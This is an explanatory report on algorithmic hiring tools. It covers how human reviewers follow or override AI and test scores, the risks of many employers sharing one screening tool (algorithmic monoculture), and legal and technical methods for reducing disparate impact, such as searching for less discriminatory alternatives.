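In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 companies that had adopted an online test for simple, solitary jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test covered personality, reasoning and computer skills. It rated 48 per cent of applicants green, 32 per cent yellow and 20 per cent red. The companies encouraged managers to use the ratings but let them hire whoever they wanted.

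The researchers measured how often each of 445 managers went against the test. They counted an exception each time a manager hired someone while an applicant with a better colour went without a job. They then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible with the same applicants and vacancies:

(yellows hired × greens not hired + reds hired × greens and yellows not hired) ÷ largest possible total

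Suppose a manager fills four jobs from five green, three yellow and two red applicants, and hires three greens and one red. The manager chose the red applicant over two greens and three yellows, which makes five exceptions. Hiring two reds and two yellows would have produced the most exceptions possible, 22. The exception rate is therefore 5 ÷ 22, or 23 per cent, close to the study's average of 22 per cent.

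Workers hired with the test stayed about a quarter longer than those hired without it, but managers who overruled the test more often hired people who left sooner. Hoffman and colleagues estimate that a company whose managers rarely overruled it (the 10th percentile) would keep new workers about 15 per cent longer than one whose managers often did (the 90th). Some applicants whom managers passed over were hired in a later month, and those rated green stayed roughly 14 per cent longer than the applicants rated red who were hired ahead of them. The output figures, which cover about a quarter of hires, show no sign that managers were giving up longer stays for faster work.

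The researchers had no data on job offers, so in some apparent exceptions every green applicant may have turned the job down. The result held when they looked only at vacancies with at least as many green applicants as jobs. It may not hold for complex work, where a manager's impression could be more useful.

The study suggests that managers' judgement made hiring less accurate on average, at least as measured by length of stay. It does not show that they discriminated, because it reports no results by race or sex. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers were often "biased or mistaken", but by bias they mean any preference that works against the company, such as liking people who share their hobbies. If the test underrated women, a manager who overruled it to hire a woman might have made the process fairer.

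### People advised by a biased model

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited people in the United States online for *No Thoughts Just AI*. They gave each person a job description, five résumés and four minutes to choose three candidates. Two candidates were white men, and two were equally qualified men who were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth lacked the qualifications. Anyone who chose three qualified men therefore had to pick two from one group and one from the other. The results cover 528 people and 1,526 choices.

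Every participant made a first choice without advice, then three more with recommendations from a simulated model. In the neutral condition, the model recommended one man from each group. In the severely biased condition, it recommended both men from one group and neither from the other. In the moderately biased condition, it favoured white candidates at the same rates as the embedding models in Wilson and Caliskan's 2024 audit, or with those rates reversed.

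The table shows how often the advice favoured white men and how often people then did. The better-paid jobs had average salaries of at least $110,000, and the lower-paid ones about $30,000 to $35,000.

| Type of advice | Advice, better-paid jobs | People, better-paid jobs | Advice, lower-paid jobs | People, lower-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
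| Moderate bias for white men | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against white men | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias for white men | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias against white men | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

When the tool's advice was neutral or moderately biased, chance could explain the small differences between the advice and people's choices. People resisted severely biased advice a little, but still followed it at least 85 per cent of the time.

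Scepticism about the model did not reliably reduce its influence. Among people who said its recommendations were unimportant to them, severely biased advice moved choices by only 4 points on average when it matched common stereotypes, with white men in the better-paid jobs, but by 49 points when it went against them. Previous hiring experience made no clear difference.

Some people took an implicit association test before choosing. The test, which some employers use in bias training, measures how quickly someone pairs racial groups with ideas such as high status. Taking it first shifted choices away from stereotypes by about 13 points, for example by making people more likely to favour Black or Hispanic men for better-paid jobs. This is an average over every kind of advice, including none, so it does not show that the test made anyone less likely to follow the model. None of the individual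 comparisons was statistically clear.

The experiment probably exaggerates how far an experienced recruiter would follow a biased tool. The four main candidates were equally good, so nobody had to pass over a better applicant to follow the advice. Each person also saw only one moderately and one severely biased set of recommendations, while a recruiter who sees hundreds might notice a pattern. However, the researchers discarded the 15 per cent of choices that included the unqualified candidate, so the results come from the more attentive participants.

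The experiment is weak evidence that recruiters are fair when they work alone, even though participants without a recommendation chose white and non-white candidates about equally. The résumés made most non-white candidates' race explicit, for instance by listing a position as an officer of a Black student union, and people in an experiment may be more careful than recruiters at work.

### Ratings with and without an AI score

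A tool's influence can also help a group that recruiters underrate. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, advertised a real web developer job in the United States. About three quarters of the 726 applicants were men. The next stage was a set of written interview questions. The researchers told randomly chosen applicants that AI would assess their answers, and told the rest that a hiring team would.

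With a hiring team, 52 per cent of women and 60 per cent of men completed the interview, compared with 69 per cent of women and 48 per cent of men with AI. Women submitted 22 per cent of the completed applications with a hiring team and 29 per cent with AI, although chance could explain that difference. In a separate survey of 129 technology workers, women were 12 percentage points more likely to expect bias from a hiring team than from AI.

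Other kinds of automation may discourage women applicants. In a 2026 experiment, Avery and colleagues tested interviews that applicants record alone, using 3,296 applicants for technology jobs. Compared with no interview, recorded interviews cut the share of applicants who continued by 45 percentage points, and live online interviews cut it by 17. Women were 5 points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview.

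In the second part of the 2024 study, 507 people who worked in technology, most with hiring experience, rated the web-developer applicants from 0 to 100. The researchers told them their ratings would help decide who got the job. When evaluators saw first names but no AI score, they gave men an average of 74.5 and women 71.6. The gap disappeared when names were hidden, so it probably came from knowing the applicant's sex.

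Other evaluators saw both the name and the AI's score, which was about the same on average for men and women. They rated men only 1.1 points higher, a gap that chance could easily explain. Seeing the score made the most difference among evaluators who believed that men are better at web development. They rated women 5.6 points lower than men without the score, and about the same as men with it.

Only 8 per cent of these evaluators' ratings were within five points of the tool's score, so they did not simply copy it. They were more likely to rate below the score for a woman than for a man. The evidence that the score narrowed the gap is also less firm than it first appears, because the difference between the average gap with and without the score could be chance. The difference is clear only near the top of the ratings, where it matters most for who gets an offer.

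The researchers combined the two parts in a simulation. Using AI at both stages raised women's share of applicants at the 90th percentile by nearly 8 percentage points, more than doubling it. Most of that increase came from the evaluators' ratings, but in the middle of the range, the increase came entirely from the change in who applied.

The two experiments are compatible because people in both moved towards the tool's recommendations. The tool that scored men and women alike therefore reduced a bias, while the one that favoured a racial group created one. Neither experiment measured how anyone performed in a job, so equal scores for men and women do not prove that the web-developer tool was accurate.

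### Judges and risk scores

Many American judges see a computer's estimate of the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a crime. Their decisions show how professionals respond to such advice over several years, when the outcome matters.

In Kentucky, judges setting bail could already see whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, the state added a recommendation not to require money bail from anyone below high risk, but did not change how the program calculated risk. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that in cases just below the high-risk line, the recommendation itself increased decisions without money bail by 30 to 40 per cent.

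Albright's explanation is that a recommendation shifts some of the blame from the judge to whoever designed it if a released defendant commits a crime. Recruiters may have a similar incentive. They can easily defend rejecting an applicant whom the software rates "low", but they take the blame if they interview that applicant and it goes badly. A vendor may describe its labels as information, as Workday does with its matching scores, but the labels could still have this effect if recruiters read them as instructions.

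But Kentucky's judges often ignored the recommendation. If they had always followed it, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points. It rose by 4, from 63 to 67 per cent, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). This is compatible with Albright's larger effect, partly because some defendants who have to pay bail can afford it and are released anyway.

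Albright found that judges also departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same predicted risk. The researcher Megan Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk when the defendant was white and higher risk when the defendant was Black. Outcomes could therefore differ by race even when a program gave both defendants the same score.

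Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied risk scores in sentencing. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but the study detected no gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. One reason, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, is that judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending. That may have been deliberate, since many people think the young deserve less punishment. A recruiter who overrides a tool may likewise be pursuing a different goal, lawful or unlawful, rather than making a mistake.

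### Overrides as evidence

Selective overriding is easier to prove than bias in unaided judgement. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that a person who overrides an algorithm brings back the ambiguity of human decisions. But if the employer keeps proper records, an investigator can see every override.

Those records make it easier to find similar applicants to compare. Suppose a tool rates 200 white and 200 Black applicants "low", and a recruiter interviews 30 of the white applicants anyway but only 10 of the Black ones. A difference that large would occur by chance less than once in 500 times. The recruiter would have to explain what the 30 had that the others lacked. If the explanation were race, this would be disparate treatment by the recruiter, even if the tool had no disparate impact.

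The comparison depends on an accurate score. If the tool underrates white applicants, a recruiter who overrides it in their favor may be correcting the error. The record also has to show what the recruiter saw and did. Many recruiters could sort applicants by score and stop reading after the first fifty. The employer could still say that a person made every decision, but nobody would have considered the applicants further down, and there would be no overrides to study.

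In a case about cash bail in Harris County, Texas, a federal judge found that the county's judges had departed from pretrial staff's release recommendations as much as 66 per cent of the time, according to *Judging Risk*, an article in the *California Law Review*. An appeals court agreed that the system was unconstitutional because individual judges' decisions were arbitrary in practice.

### Rules that exempt advisory tools

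Some rules apply only when software makes the decision or dominates it. New York City's audit law, for example, covers a tool only if its output replaces human judgement or outweighs every other factor. Wilson and colleagues point out that processes with a human reviewer often receive less scrutiny than those without one. If reviewers follow moderately biased recommendations as closely as participants did in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, an exempt tool could exclude as many applicants as one that decides alone. An employer might also add a reviewer mainly to avoid an audit.

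The case for an exemption is that a tool nobody follows can do little harm, and auditing every minor aid would be expensive. Kentucky's small rise in releases shows that official advice can have much less effect than its designers expect. But a person's formal right to disagree with a tool is not evidence of how much influence the tool has. An employer would need records of how often its recruiters depart from the recommendations, and those same records would expose selective overriding.

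*BiasLab* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act classifies software by its use, and treats systems used to recruit, filter or evaluate applicants as high-risk. But an audit of the tool alone would have missed what happened in Kentucky, where defendants with the same predicted risk were treated differently. To catch a similar disparity in hiring, an auditor would have to compare groups on the tool's recommendations, the recruiters' decisions, and how often the two differed.

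## What happens when many employers use the same tool

A tool that applies the same rule to every applicant removes the luck of which recruiter reads an application. But if many employers use that tool, an applicant it wrongly rejects may be rejected by all of them. Researchers call this shared use of one tool algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farms that plant a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease.

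### The case for a single rule

At the company Li and colleagues studied, some recruiters were much stricter than others, so an applicant's chance of an interview depended partly on which recruiter they happened to get. The recruiters seemed to disagree more about how high the standard should be than about which applicants were best. Jabarian and Henkel also attributed the success of AI interviews to their consistency. Both findings are indirect, because it is hard to tell from recruiters' averages how often two of them would disagree about the same person.

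A fixed scoring rule gives the same application the same score every time, which no recruiter can guarantee. But some software is also inconsistent. Privacy International found that identical CVs received different scores.

One rule also gives a court a single practice to examine, whereas the women suing Wal-Mart could not point to one. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when every outcome depends on one ranking.

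### Ten employers and one mistake

Suppose a qualified woman applies to ten employers, each of which wrongly rejects half the people like her. If the employers make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. If all ten use one tool and it gives the same answer each time, the chance is 1 in 2. People like her receive five rejections on average in both cases, but with the shared tool, half of them receive ten rejections and the rest receive none.

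Real recruiters fall between these extremes, because they share some prejudices. Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with non-native accents. But Kline and colleagues found that racial discrimination was concentrated in a minority of companies, so someone rejected by one of them could do better elsewhere.

*Monocultural Biases* (2026) warns that language models could replace this uneven pattern with the same bias across the whole labour market. Gao and colleagues found some sign of a common direction across providers, as models that favoured Black names also tended to favour women. Most of the gaps were small, but an applicant disadvantaged by one might face it at many employers.

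### Why a better tool can leave employers worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared tool can leave employers with worse staff overall, even when it is more accurate than their own recruiters. Employers who accept some unfairness to applicants in the hope of hiring better staff may therefore end up with worse staff.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Any given candidate is worth the same to both firms, but the firms have only imperfect rankings to go by. Each can use its own human evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. They hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available. The proof has five steps:

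1. Suppose the algorithm is only as accurate as the evaluators, and the firm hiring first uses it. The second firm does better with its own evaluator. If the two rankings disagree about the best candidate, it gets its own first choice, whereas the shared ranking would leave it with a second choice.
2. If the algorithm were perfect, both firms would want it. At some level of accuracy in between, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well with either method.
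3. At that level, when both firms use the algorithm, each does exactly as well as it would with its own evaluator against a rival using the algorithm.
4. A firm using its own evaluator would prefer a rival that did the same, because a less accurate rival is less likely to take the best candidate. Both firms would therefore do better if neither used the algorithm.
5. If the algorithm becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm prefers it whatever the other does, yet both are still worse off than if neither used it.

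For example, suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. The evaluators rank the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm 60 per cent. The calculation uses the Mallows model, one of the two models of ranking error that Kleinberg and Raghavan consider. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for the evaluators and 0.46 for the algorithm. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

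| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm gains by choosing the algorithm, whatever its rival does. When both choose it, each ends up with 6.18 rather than 6.21.

The loss in this example is only half a per cent. Kleinberg and Raghavan report a loss of about 4 per cent in one of their own examples and almost none in another. Under some assumptions about the errors in a ranking, sharing it does no harm.

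Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when firms choose their own sources of advice, the people they hire are together worth at least half as much as under the best possible choice of sources, however many firms and tools there are. This guarantee assumes that each source is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. A tool that usually ranked women below weaker male candidates would break that assumption, and the guarantee weakens as violations become more severe.

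### Shared data and shared errors

Employers can make the same mistakes without buying the same product, because vendors may train their tools on the same records or build them on the same language model. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measured repeated failure by comparing how often every model fails the same person with how often that would happen if the models failed people independently:

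H = P(every model fails the person) ÷ [P(model 1 fails) × P(model 2 fails) × …]

An H of 1 means that repeated failure is no more common than chance would produce. For the ten employers sharing one tool, H is 0.5 ÷ 0.5¹⁰, or 512.

The researchers trained groups of models on data such as credit and census records. Some groups used the same records, and others used separate samples of the same data. Training on the same records generally increased repeated failure but barely changed the models' error rates, so testing accuracy alone would not reveal the problem. The effect was larger for individuals than for racial groups.

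Results were mixed when models for different tasks shared a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular uses. In the image tests, contrary to the researchers' expectations, models trained from scratch produced more repeated failure than those built on a shared foundation. None of the experiments involved hiring decisions.

Language models from different companies also make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent expected from random guessing. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. A test of 20 models on résumés gave a similar result, although the researchers treated subjective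 human ratings as the correct answers.

Kim and colleagues then simulated a market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. The middle figure in this table comes from the simulation, and the other two from simple arithmetic.

| How 20 firms rank applicants | Applicants with no interview anywhere |
|---|---|
| Independently and at random | 0.3% |
| Each with a randomly chosen language model | About 20% |
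| All with the same ranking | 75% |

Using different models helped a lot, but many more applicants still missed out than if the firms had decided independently. Some of them may have been poor matches for the job, which any competent screener would notice.

The same doubt applies to *Monocultural Biases*, which simulated hiring with models from ten providers. Models given further training after learning to predict text rejected 17.3 per cent of applicants everywhere, compared with 5.6 per cent for models without it. The further training also made models better at selecting applicants for their skills and experience, so some of the increase may be because the models correctly agreed on which applicants were weaker.

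### Repeated rejection by one vendor's models

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined records of 4.2 million applications made between 2018 and 2022 through pymetrics, a vendor that assesses applicants with online games. The games measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its own database. Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could affect every application in that period.

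Among people who applied for four positions, 10 per cent were not recommended for any of them. The models turned down 41.8 per cent of applications on average, so if their decisions had been independent, the share would have been roughly 3 per cent (0.418⁴). Among those who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent were not recommended for any, which was also more than expected by chance. But only 522 people applied for exactly ten, so that is about 20 people.

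Some of those people may have been unsuited to every job they sought, and the researchers had no measure of ability. They compared the results with callbacks from Kline and colleagues' experiment, where repeated rejection was as common as it would be if employers had decided independently. However, Kline and colleagues made their fictitious applicants about equally attractive, which removes a major reason for employers to agree. The comparison therefore cannot show that recruiters would have given pymetrics' applicants more varied answers.

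A vendor's overall figures can also hide racial disparities in individual positions. Across all positions in the records, the models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. But in 10.6 per cent of the positions with enough data, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Those positions received 26 per cent of all applications from Black applicants. These figures cover only the minority of applicants who reported their race.

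### When arbitrary rejection becomes a moral wrong

Discrimination law offers no remedy when a tool repeatedly rejects someone for a reason unrelated to any protected trait. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman argue that the person may still have been morally wronged. Creel also worked on both Bommasani studies.

Creel and Hellman argue that it is wrong to exclude someone from a broad range of opportunities without a good reason, whether or not the other people excluded belong to the same social group. They accept that an arbitrary decision does not usually wrong anyone just by being arbitrary. A woman rejected by one employer's model because of a meaningless quirk in its data can apply elsewhere. But if many employers use the same model, or different models trained on the same data, the quirk can shut her out of many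 opportunities.

Hedden and Raghavan reply that sharing a tool does not change the number of jobs. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one either way. An employer whose first choice has taken another job moves down the list, so a person rejected by one firm may still be hired by the next. It is also unclear whether shared or separate tools would be worse for any particular group. If every available tool were extremely biased against some group, sharing one would guarantee that a group was shut out. If none were, sharing one would prevent this, while separate tools could still shut out a group by chance.

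This is a good answer to the claim that monoculture leaves more people unemployed, but it is less convincing about qualified people who keep losing to weaker applicants. Hedden and Raghavan point out that rankings from decent tools will change as people gain experience and credentials. That would not help an applicant whom a tool marks down for a stammer. Their argument also assumes that employers rank everyone and keep going until they fill the job, but an employer with a fixed pass mark might reject a good applicant and leave the job vacant.

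### Different settings, lotteries and competition

Employers that share a vendor can still make different decisions, because they have different jobs to fill and can choose different settings. Bommasani and colleagues had 939 of the pymetrics applicants scored by 495 of its models, and every applicant passed at least 52. But people tend to apply for similar jobs. In a simulation limited to models that had applicants in common, a person needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of failing everywhere to below 1 in 1,000, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

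Creel would rather have employers add some randomness to their decisions. If each of the ten employers sharing a tool also interviewed a random tenth of the people the tool rejects, the qualified woman's chance of getting no interview would fall from 50 per cent to about 17 per cent (0.5 × 0.9¹⁰). The employers would also learn how some rejected applicants perform, which would reduce the selective labels problem. But they would have to hold more interviews or turn away people with higher scores. Hedden and Raghavan are not convinced that fairness requires a lottery, since some applicants have a stronger claim to the job than others.

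They accept that employers using separate tools may collectively learn more about unfamiliar candidates. In their simulations, a single ordinary tool chose worse candidates than many independent tools did. A tool that combined all the separate assessments chose best, but they doubt it would be practical to build.

Competition could also limit the harm. If rivals all overlook the same good people, an employer can gain by using a different tool to find them. But employers rarely learn how good the people they rejected were, so they may not notice the opportunity. And Kim and colleagues' results suggest that vendors competing on accuracy may end up with models that make increasingly similar mistakes.

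### Concentration in the market

By May 2023, over 60 per cent of the Fortune 100 and eight of the ten largest federal agencies used algorithms from the vendor HireVue, according to Bommasani and colleagues' 2026 study. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) gives the same figures for an unnamed screening service and describes such concentration as a severe bottleneck that can close off many opportunities at once. Gao and colleagues, citing a news report, say that virtually all Fortune 500 companies use Workday's screening software. The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* (2026) calls Workday the dominant human resources platform.

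These figures count customers rather than decisions. A company might use HireVue for only a few jobs, or buy Workday's software and switch off its matching scores. Employers with the same vendor may also use different models. Of the 555 models in the pymetrics records, only 42 screened applicants for more than one company. But counting vendors could understate concentration if competing products rely on the same language model. A better measure would be the share of all applications that each model scores, but nobody seems to have published that figure.

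## Whether a tool may be adjusted to narrow a gap between groups

A single correction to a tool that many employers share can affect all their applicants. A developer can change a scoring rule and test it on old applications within a day, while a company that retrains its recruiters may never find out whether they now judge people differently. But American law bans the easiest adjustment, a separate pass mark for each group, and it is unsettled whether several others are legal.

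### Deleting sex or race

Removing the protected trait from a tool's inputs is easy but often does very little to narrow the gap between groups. The research institute Stanford HAI points out that Amazon's résumé model did not explicitly distinguish between male and female applicants, yet it marked down graduates of women's colleges.

Deletion can even widen a gap. Suppose a tool learns from the 100 men and 100 women below, scores applicants just like them, and passes everyone whose predicted chance of doing well is at least 50 per cent.

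| Work history | Men | Men who did well | Women | Women who did well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 70 | 42 | 40 | 24 |
| Career gap | 20 | 4 | 20 | 12 |
| No experience | 10 | 2 | 40 | 8 |

A tool trained on data that include each person's sex counts a career gap against men but not against women. It passes 70 men and 60 women, an impact ratio of 0.86. Without data on sex, the tool can use only the overall result for people with career gaps. Only 16 of those 40 people did well, so it rejects them all. The number of women who pass falls to 40, and the ratio falls to 0.57.

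If only 4 of the 20 women with career gaps had done well, the same as the men, both versions would have passed 70 men and 40 women, so deleting sex would have changed nothing.

### Other adjustments and their costs

A developer can also remove proxies for a protected trait, such as postcodes and college names. This may narrow the gap further, but it makes the tool less accurate if those facts help predict good work. The remaining facts may still reveal the trait, as Gillis and Spiess found with mortgage data.

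Changing the outcome a tool predicts can narrow a gap with little or no loss of accuracy. When Obermeyer and colleagues had an algorithm predict illness instead of medical spending, it predicted about as well and the racial disparity shrank substantially. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from American tax audits. Models that predicted how much money an audit would recover had less disparate impact than models that predicted only whether there was fraud, and they needed no new data. An employer with no better measure of good work would have to collect data for one, which could take years.

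Reweighting makes some past workers count for more than others in training. Suppose managers rated 48 of 80 men and 6 of 20 women as successful, which is 54 per cent of all the workers. At that rate, 10.8 of the women would have been rated successful. The developer therefore counts each successful woman as 1.8 people and each unsuccessful one as about 0.66, and makes smaller corrections for the men. Men and women then have equal success rates in the training data. This helps if the managers' ratings were biased, but if the ratings were accurate, the tool will overestimate some women.

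A fairness constraint makes the gap part of the trainer's goal. Instead of minimising prediction errors alone, the trainer minimises:

error + λ × gap

The developer chooses λ, which sets how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap. A related method, adversarial debiasing, trains a second model to predict each person's group from the first model's scores, and penalises the first model when those predictions are accurate. Upstart's *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing* describes the online lender's use of the method.

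An employer can set a separate cut-off for each group without retraining the tool. In the earlier example of a retailer's tool, men scored 70 on average and women 58. Pass marks of 70 for men and 58 for women would pass half of each group and raise the impact ratio to 1. A woman who scored 60 would then pass, while a man who scored 68 would fail. The retailer would hire some weaker salespeople if the scores were accurate, but better ones if the scores underrated women by enough.

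### Equally accurate models with different gaps

Two models can make the same number of mistakes but make them about different people. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and half of each group is qualified.

| | Qualified people rejected | Unqualified people accepted | Accuracy | Men accepted | Women accepted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 women | 20 men | 80% | 70 | 30 | 0.43 |
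| Model B | 10 men, 10 women | 10 men, 10 women | 80% | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |

Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. It occurs in practice because training usually involves random choices, such as which records to use and in what order. A developer who runs the same training program twice can get two models with similar accuracy but different gaps between groups, though the gaps rarely differ as much as these do.

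Black and colleagues conclude that a developer whose tool has a disparate impact can almost always find an equally accurate one with a smaller gap between groups, but they don't promise a large improvement. If a tool makes few mistakes, there is little room to narrow the gap by changing which applicants it gets wrong.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, worked out where accuracy and equal selection start to conflict. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are qualified. A perfect tool would accept exactly those people, leaving a gap of 20 percentage points. To accept 50 of each, it would have to reject 10 qualified men and accept 10 unqualified women, making 20 mistakes in 200 decisions. So if both kinds of mistake matter equally, any tool with an accuracy of 90 per cent or less has a possible alternative that is at least as accurate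 and has no gap. Predictions of job performance are usually much less accurate than that, so an employer could rarely argue that accuracy makes a gap unavoidable. But the calculation assumes that the developer already knows who is qualified, so it does not show that anyone could find such an alternative in practice.

### Who should search

In a disparate impact case, the worker normally has to identify a less discriminatory alternative. Black, Barocas, Kim and colleagues argue that this makes little sense for algorithms. Developers already compare the accuracy of many versions of a model and could compare the gaps between groups at the same time, while a rejected applicant has neither the data nor the software used to train the model. The researchers would require an employer to show, as part of business necessity, that it made a reasonable search for a less discriminatory alternative before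 using the tool.

Older law gives some support for requiring employers to look for less discriminatory alternatives. In Robinson v. Lorillard Corp. (1971), a federal appeals court required employers to show that no acceptable alternative would have less racial impact. The Supreme Court later described alternatives as something for the worker to prove, and Congress followed that approach in 1991. But in EEOC v. Dial Corp. (2006), another appeals court held that an employer's burden included showing that other measures could not achieve the same result. Under the 1978 Guidelines, an employer should also look for alternatives when it validates a test.

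Under this proposal, what counts as reasonable would depend on the size of the gap, the employer's resources and what similar companies do. An employer could not refuse to change a tool merely because it had already paid for it.

Upstart's experience shows how such a search might work. After concerns about discrimination, the company let an independent monitor examine its lending model. The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants at a lower rate than white applicants, then looked for alternatives by testing every subset of the model's inputs and adjusting its training settings. Several versions narrowed the gap, and their performance was within the margin of uncertainty around that of Upstart's own model. Upstart replied that the monitor's alternative would "unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models", and the two sides never agreed on how to judge whether models perform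 equally well. The monitor's work took most of two years, and Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement.

Black and colleagues see the delay as a reason to make developers search for alternatives. The case also shows that a search may not settle anything unless the parties first agree on what "equally accurate" means. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) reports that some lenders accept alternatives that perform within one or two percentage points of the current model, while others accept any that outperform an earlier version of their own system. In hiring, accuracy is hard to measure because employers see the job performance only of the people they hire, which is known as the selective labels problem.

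### What searches have found

Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, developed a more exhaustive method. It covers linear models, which give points for each fact about a borrower and approve anyone above a certain total. If f₀ is the lender's model, the method looks for the model f that solves this problem:

minimise gap(f), subject to FNR(f) ≤ FNR(f₀) and FPR(f) ≤ FPR(f₀)

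The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of good borrowers that a model rejects, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad borrowers it approves. The gap is the difference between two groups' FNRs. The alternative model has to narrow this gap without raising either error rate, though the researchers allowed half a point of leeway in half of their tests. The method can also help a defendant, because it can sometimes prove that no linear model would do better.

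The researchers ran 18 tests, using two credit data sets and one on income. They found an alternative with a smaller gap in all of them, and the gap was still smaller on new data in 15. But on new data the alternatives often exceeded the limits on mistakes. In the credit tests, all 12 alternatives approved a larger share of bad borrowers than the original models did. In one test that share rose from 34 to 62 per cent, although the share of good borrowers rejected fell by half. A lender could reasonably argue that such a model is not equally effective.

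A developer searching for a less discriminatory model also needs to know when to stop. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes training another model only while the expected reduction in the gap is worth the cost. The method uses the models trained so far to put an upper limit on that expected reduction, which a company could show to a court. On credit and housing data, after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than ten, each additional model brought an improvement of only hundredths of a percentage point. This result covers only repeated runs of one training procedure, so a developer might still gain more by collecting better data or predicting a different outcome.

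### Why an improvement can vanish

When a developer tests many models and picks the one with the smallest gap between groups, that gap is small partly by chance. Suppose the developer trains 100 models that all have a true gap of 10 points, and tests each on a different sample of 1,000 men and 1,000 women. The smallest measured gap will typically be only 4 or 5 points. When the employer uses that model on new applicants, the gap will tend to be close to 10.

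Laufer and colleagues repeatedly took 100 versions of a model, picked the one with the smallest gap between groups on one set of people, and measured that version's gap on another set. On a large income data set, the chosen version's gap was 0.6 to 4.5 points smaller than the average version's. Choosing this way lowered accuracy for some types of model and raised it slightly for others.

On a credit data set of only 1,000 people, chance could explain every change. Of the 100 versions, the one that looked best had the smallest gap on new people at most 1.8 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for a version picked at random. The original gap was also very small, which left little to improve. Many employers have even fewer records for a particular job.

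The same problem affects plaintiffs' evidence. A plaintiff's expert could build a rule that memorises past applicants, reproduces the employer's old records perfectly and accepts equal shares of men and women among later applicants, but is useless for judging anyone new. Laufer and colleagues therefore argue that a court must look beyond measured results to identify a less discriminatory alternative. It must ask whether the model can reasonably be expected to perform as well and exclude fewer people in future, and be more suspicious of a complicated model than of a simple one. They also warn against penalising a company just because it rejected a version that later proved less discriminatory, since a company searching in good faith will sometimes do that.

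### The ban on adjusting scores by group

In the 1980s, the US Employment Service, which refers job seekers to employers, ranked each person's aptitude test score only against the scores of others in the same racial group. Congress banned this practice, known as race-norming, in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The Act prohibits employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban applies even when the employer has good intentions, so the retailer could not use its two pass marks. The provision does not mention age or disability.

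Kim notes in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that a program that scores résumés might not count as an employment test. Even if it doesn't, she thinks setting a fixed share of successful applicants for each group would probably be unlawful, because the Supreme Court is hostile to anything resembling a quota.

### Using group data only in design

A developer needs data on race or sex to measure a gap, reweight records or apply a fairness constraint, but the finished screener does not need that data. Kim argues that such design is often lawful, because an employer can take account of race without treating anyone worse for it. Suppose an employer discovers that supervisors rated Black workers below equally productive colleagues, and removes those ratings from the training data. Some white applicants will lose an advantage, but they had no right to be judged by a biased model. Kim compares this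 to advertising jobs more widely to attract Black applicants, which courts have allowed even though it creates more competition for everyone else.

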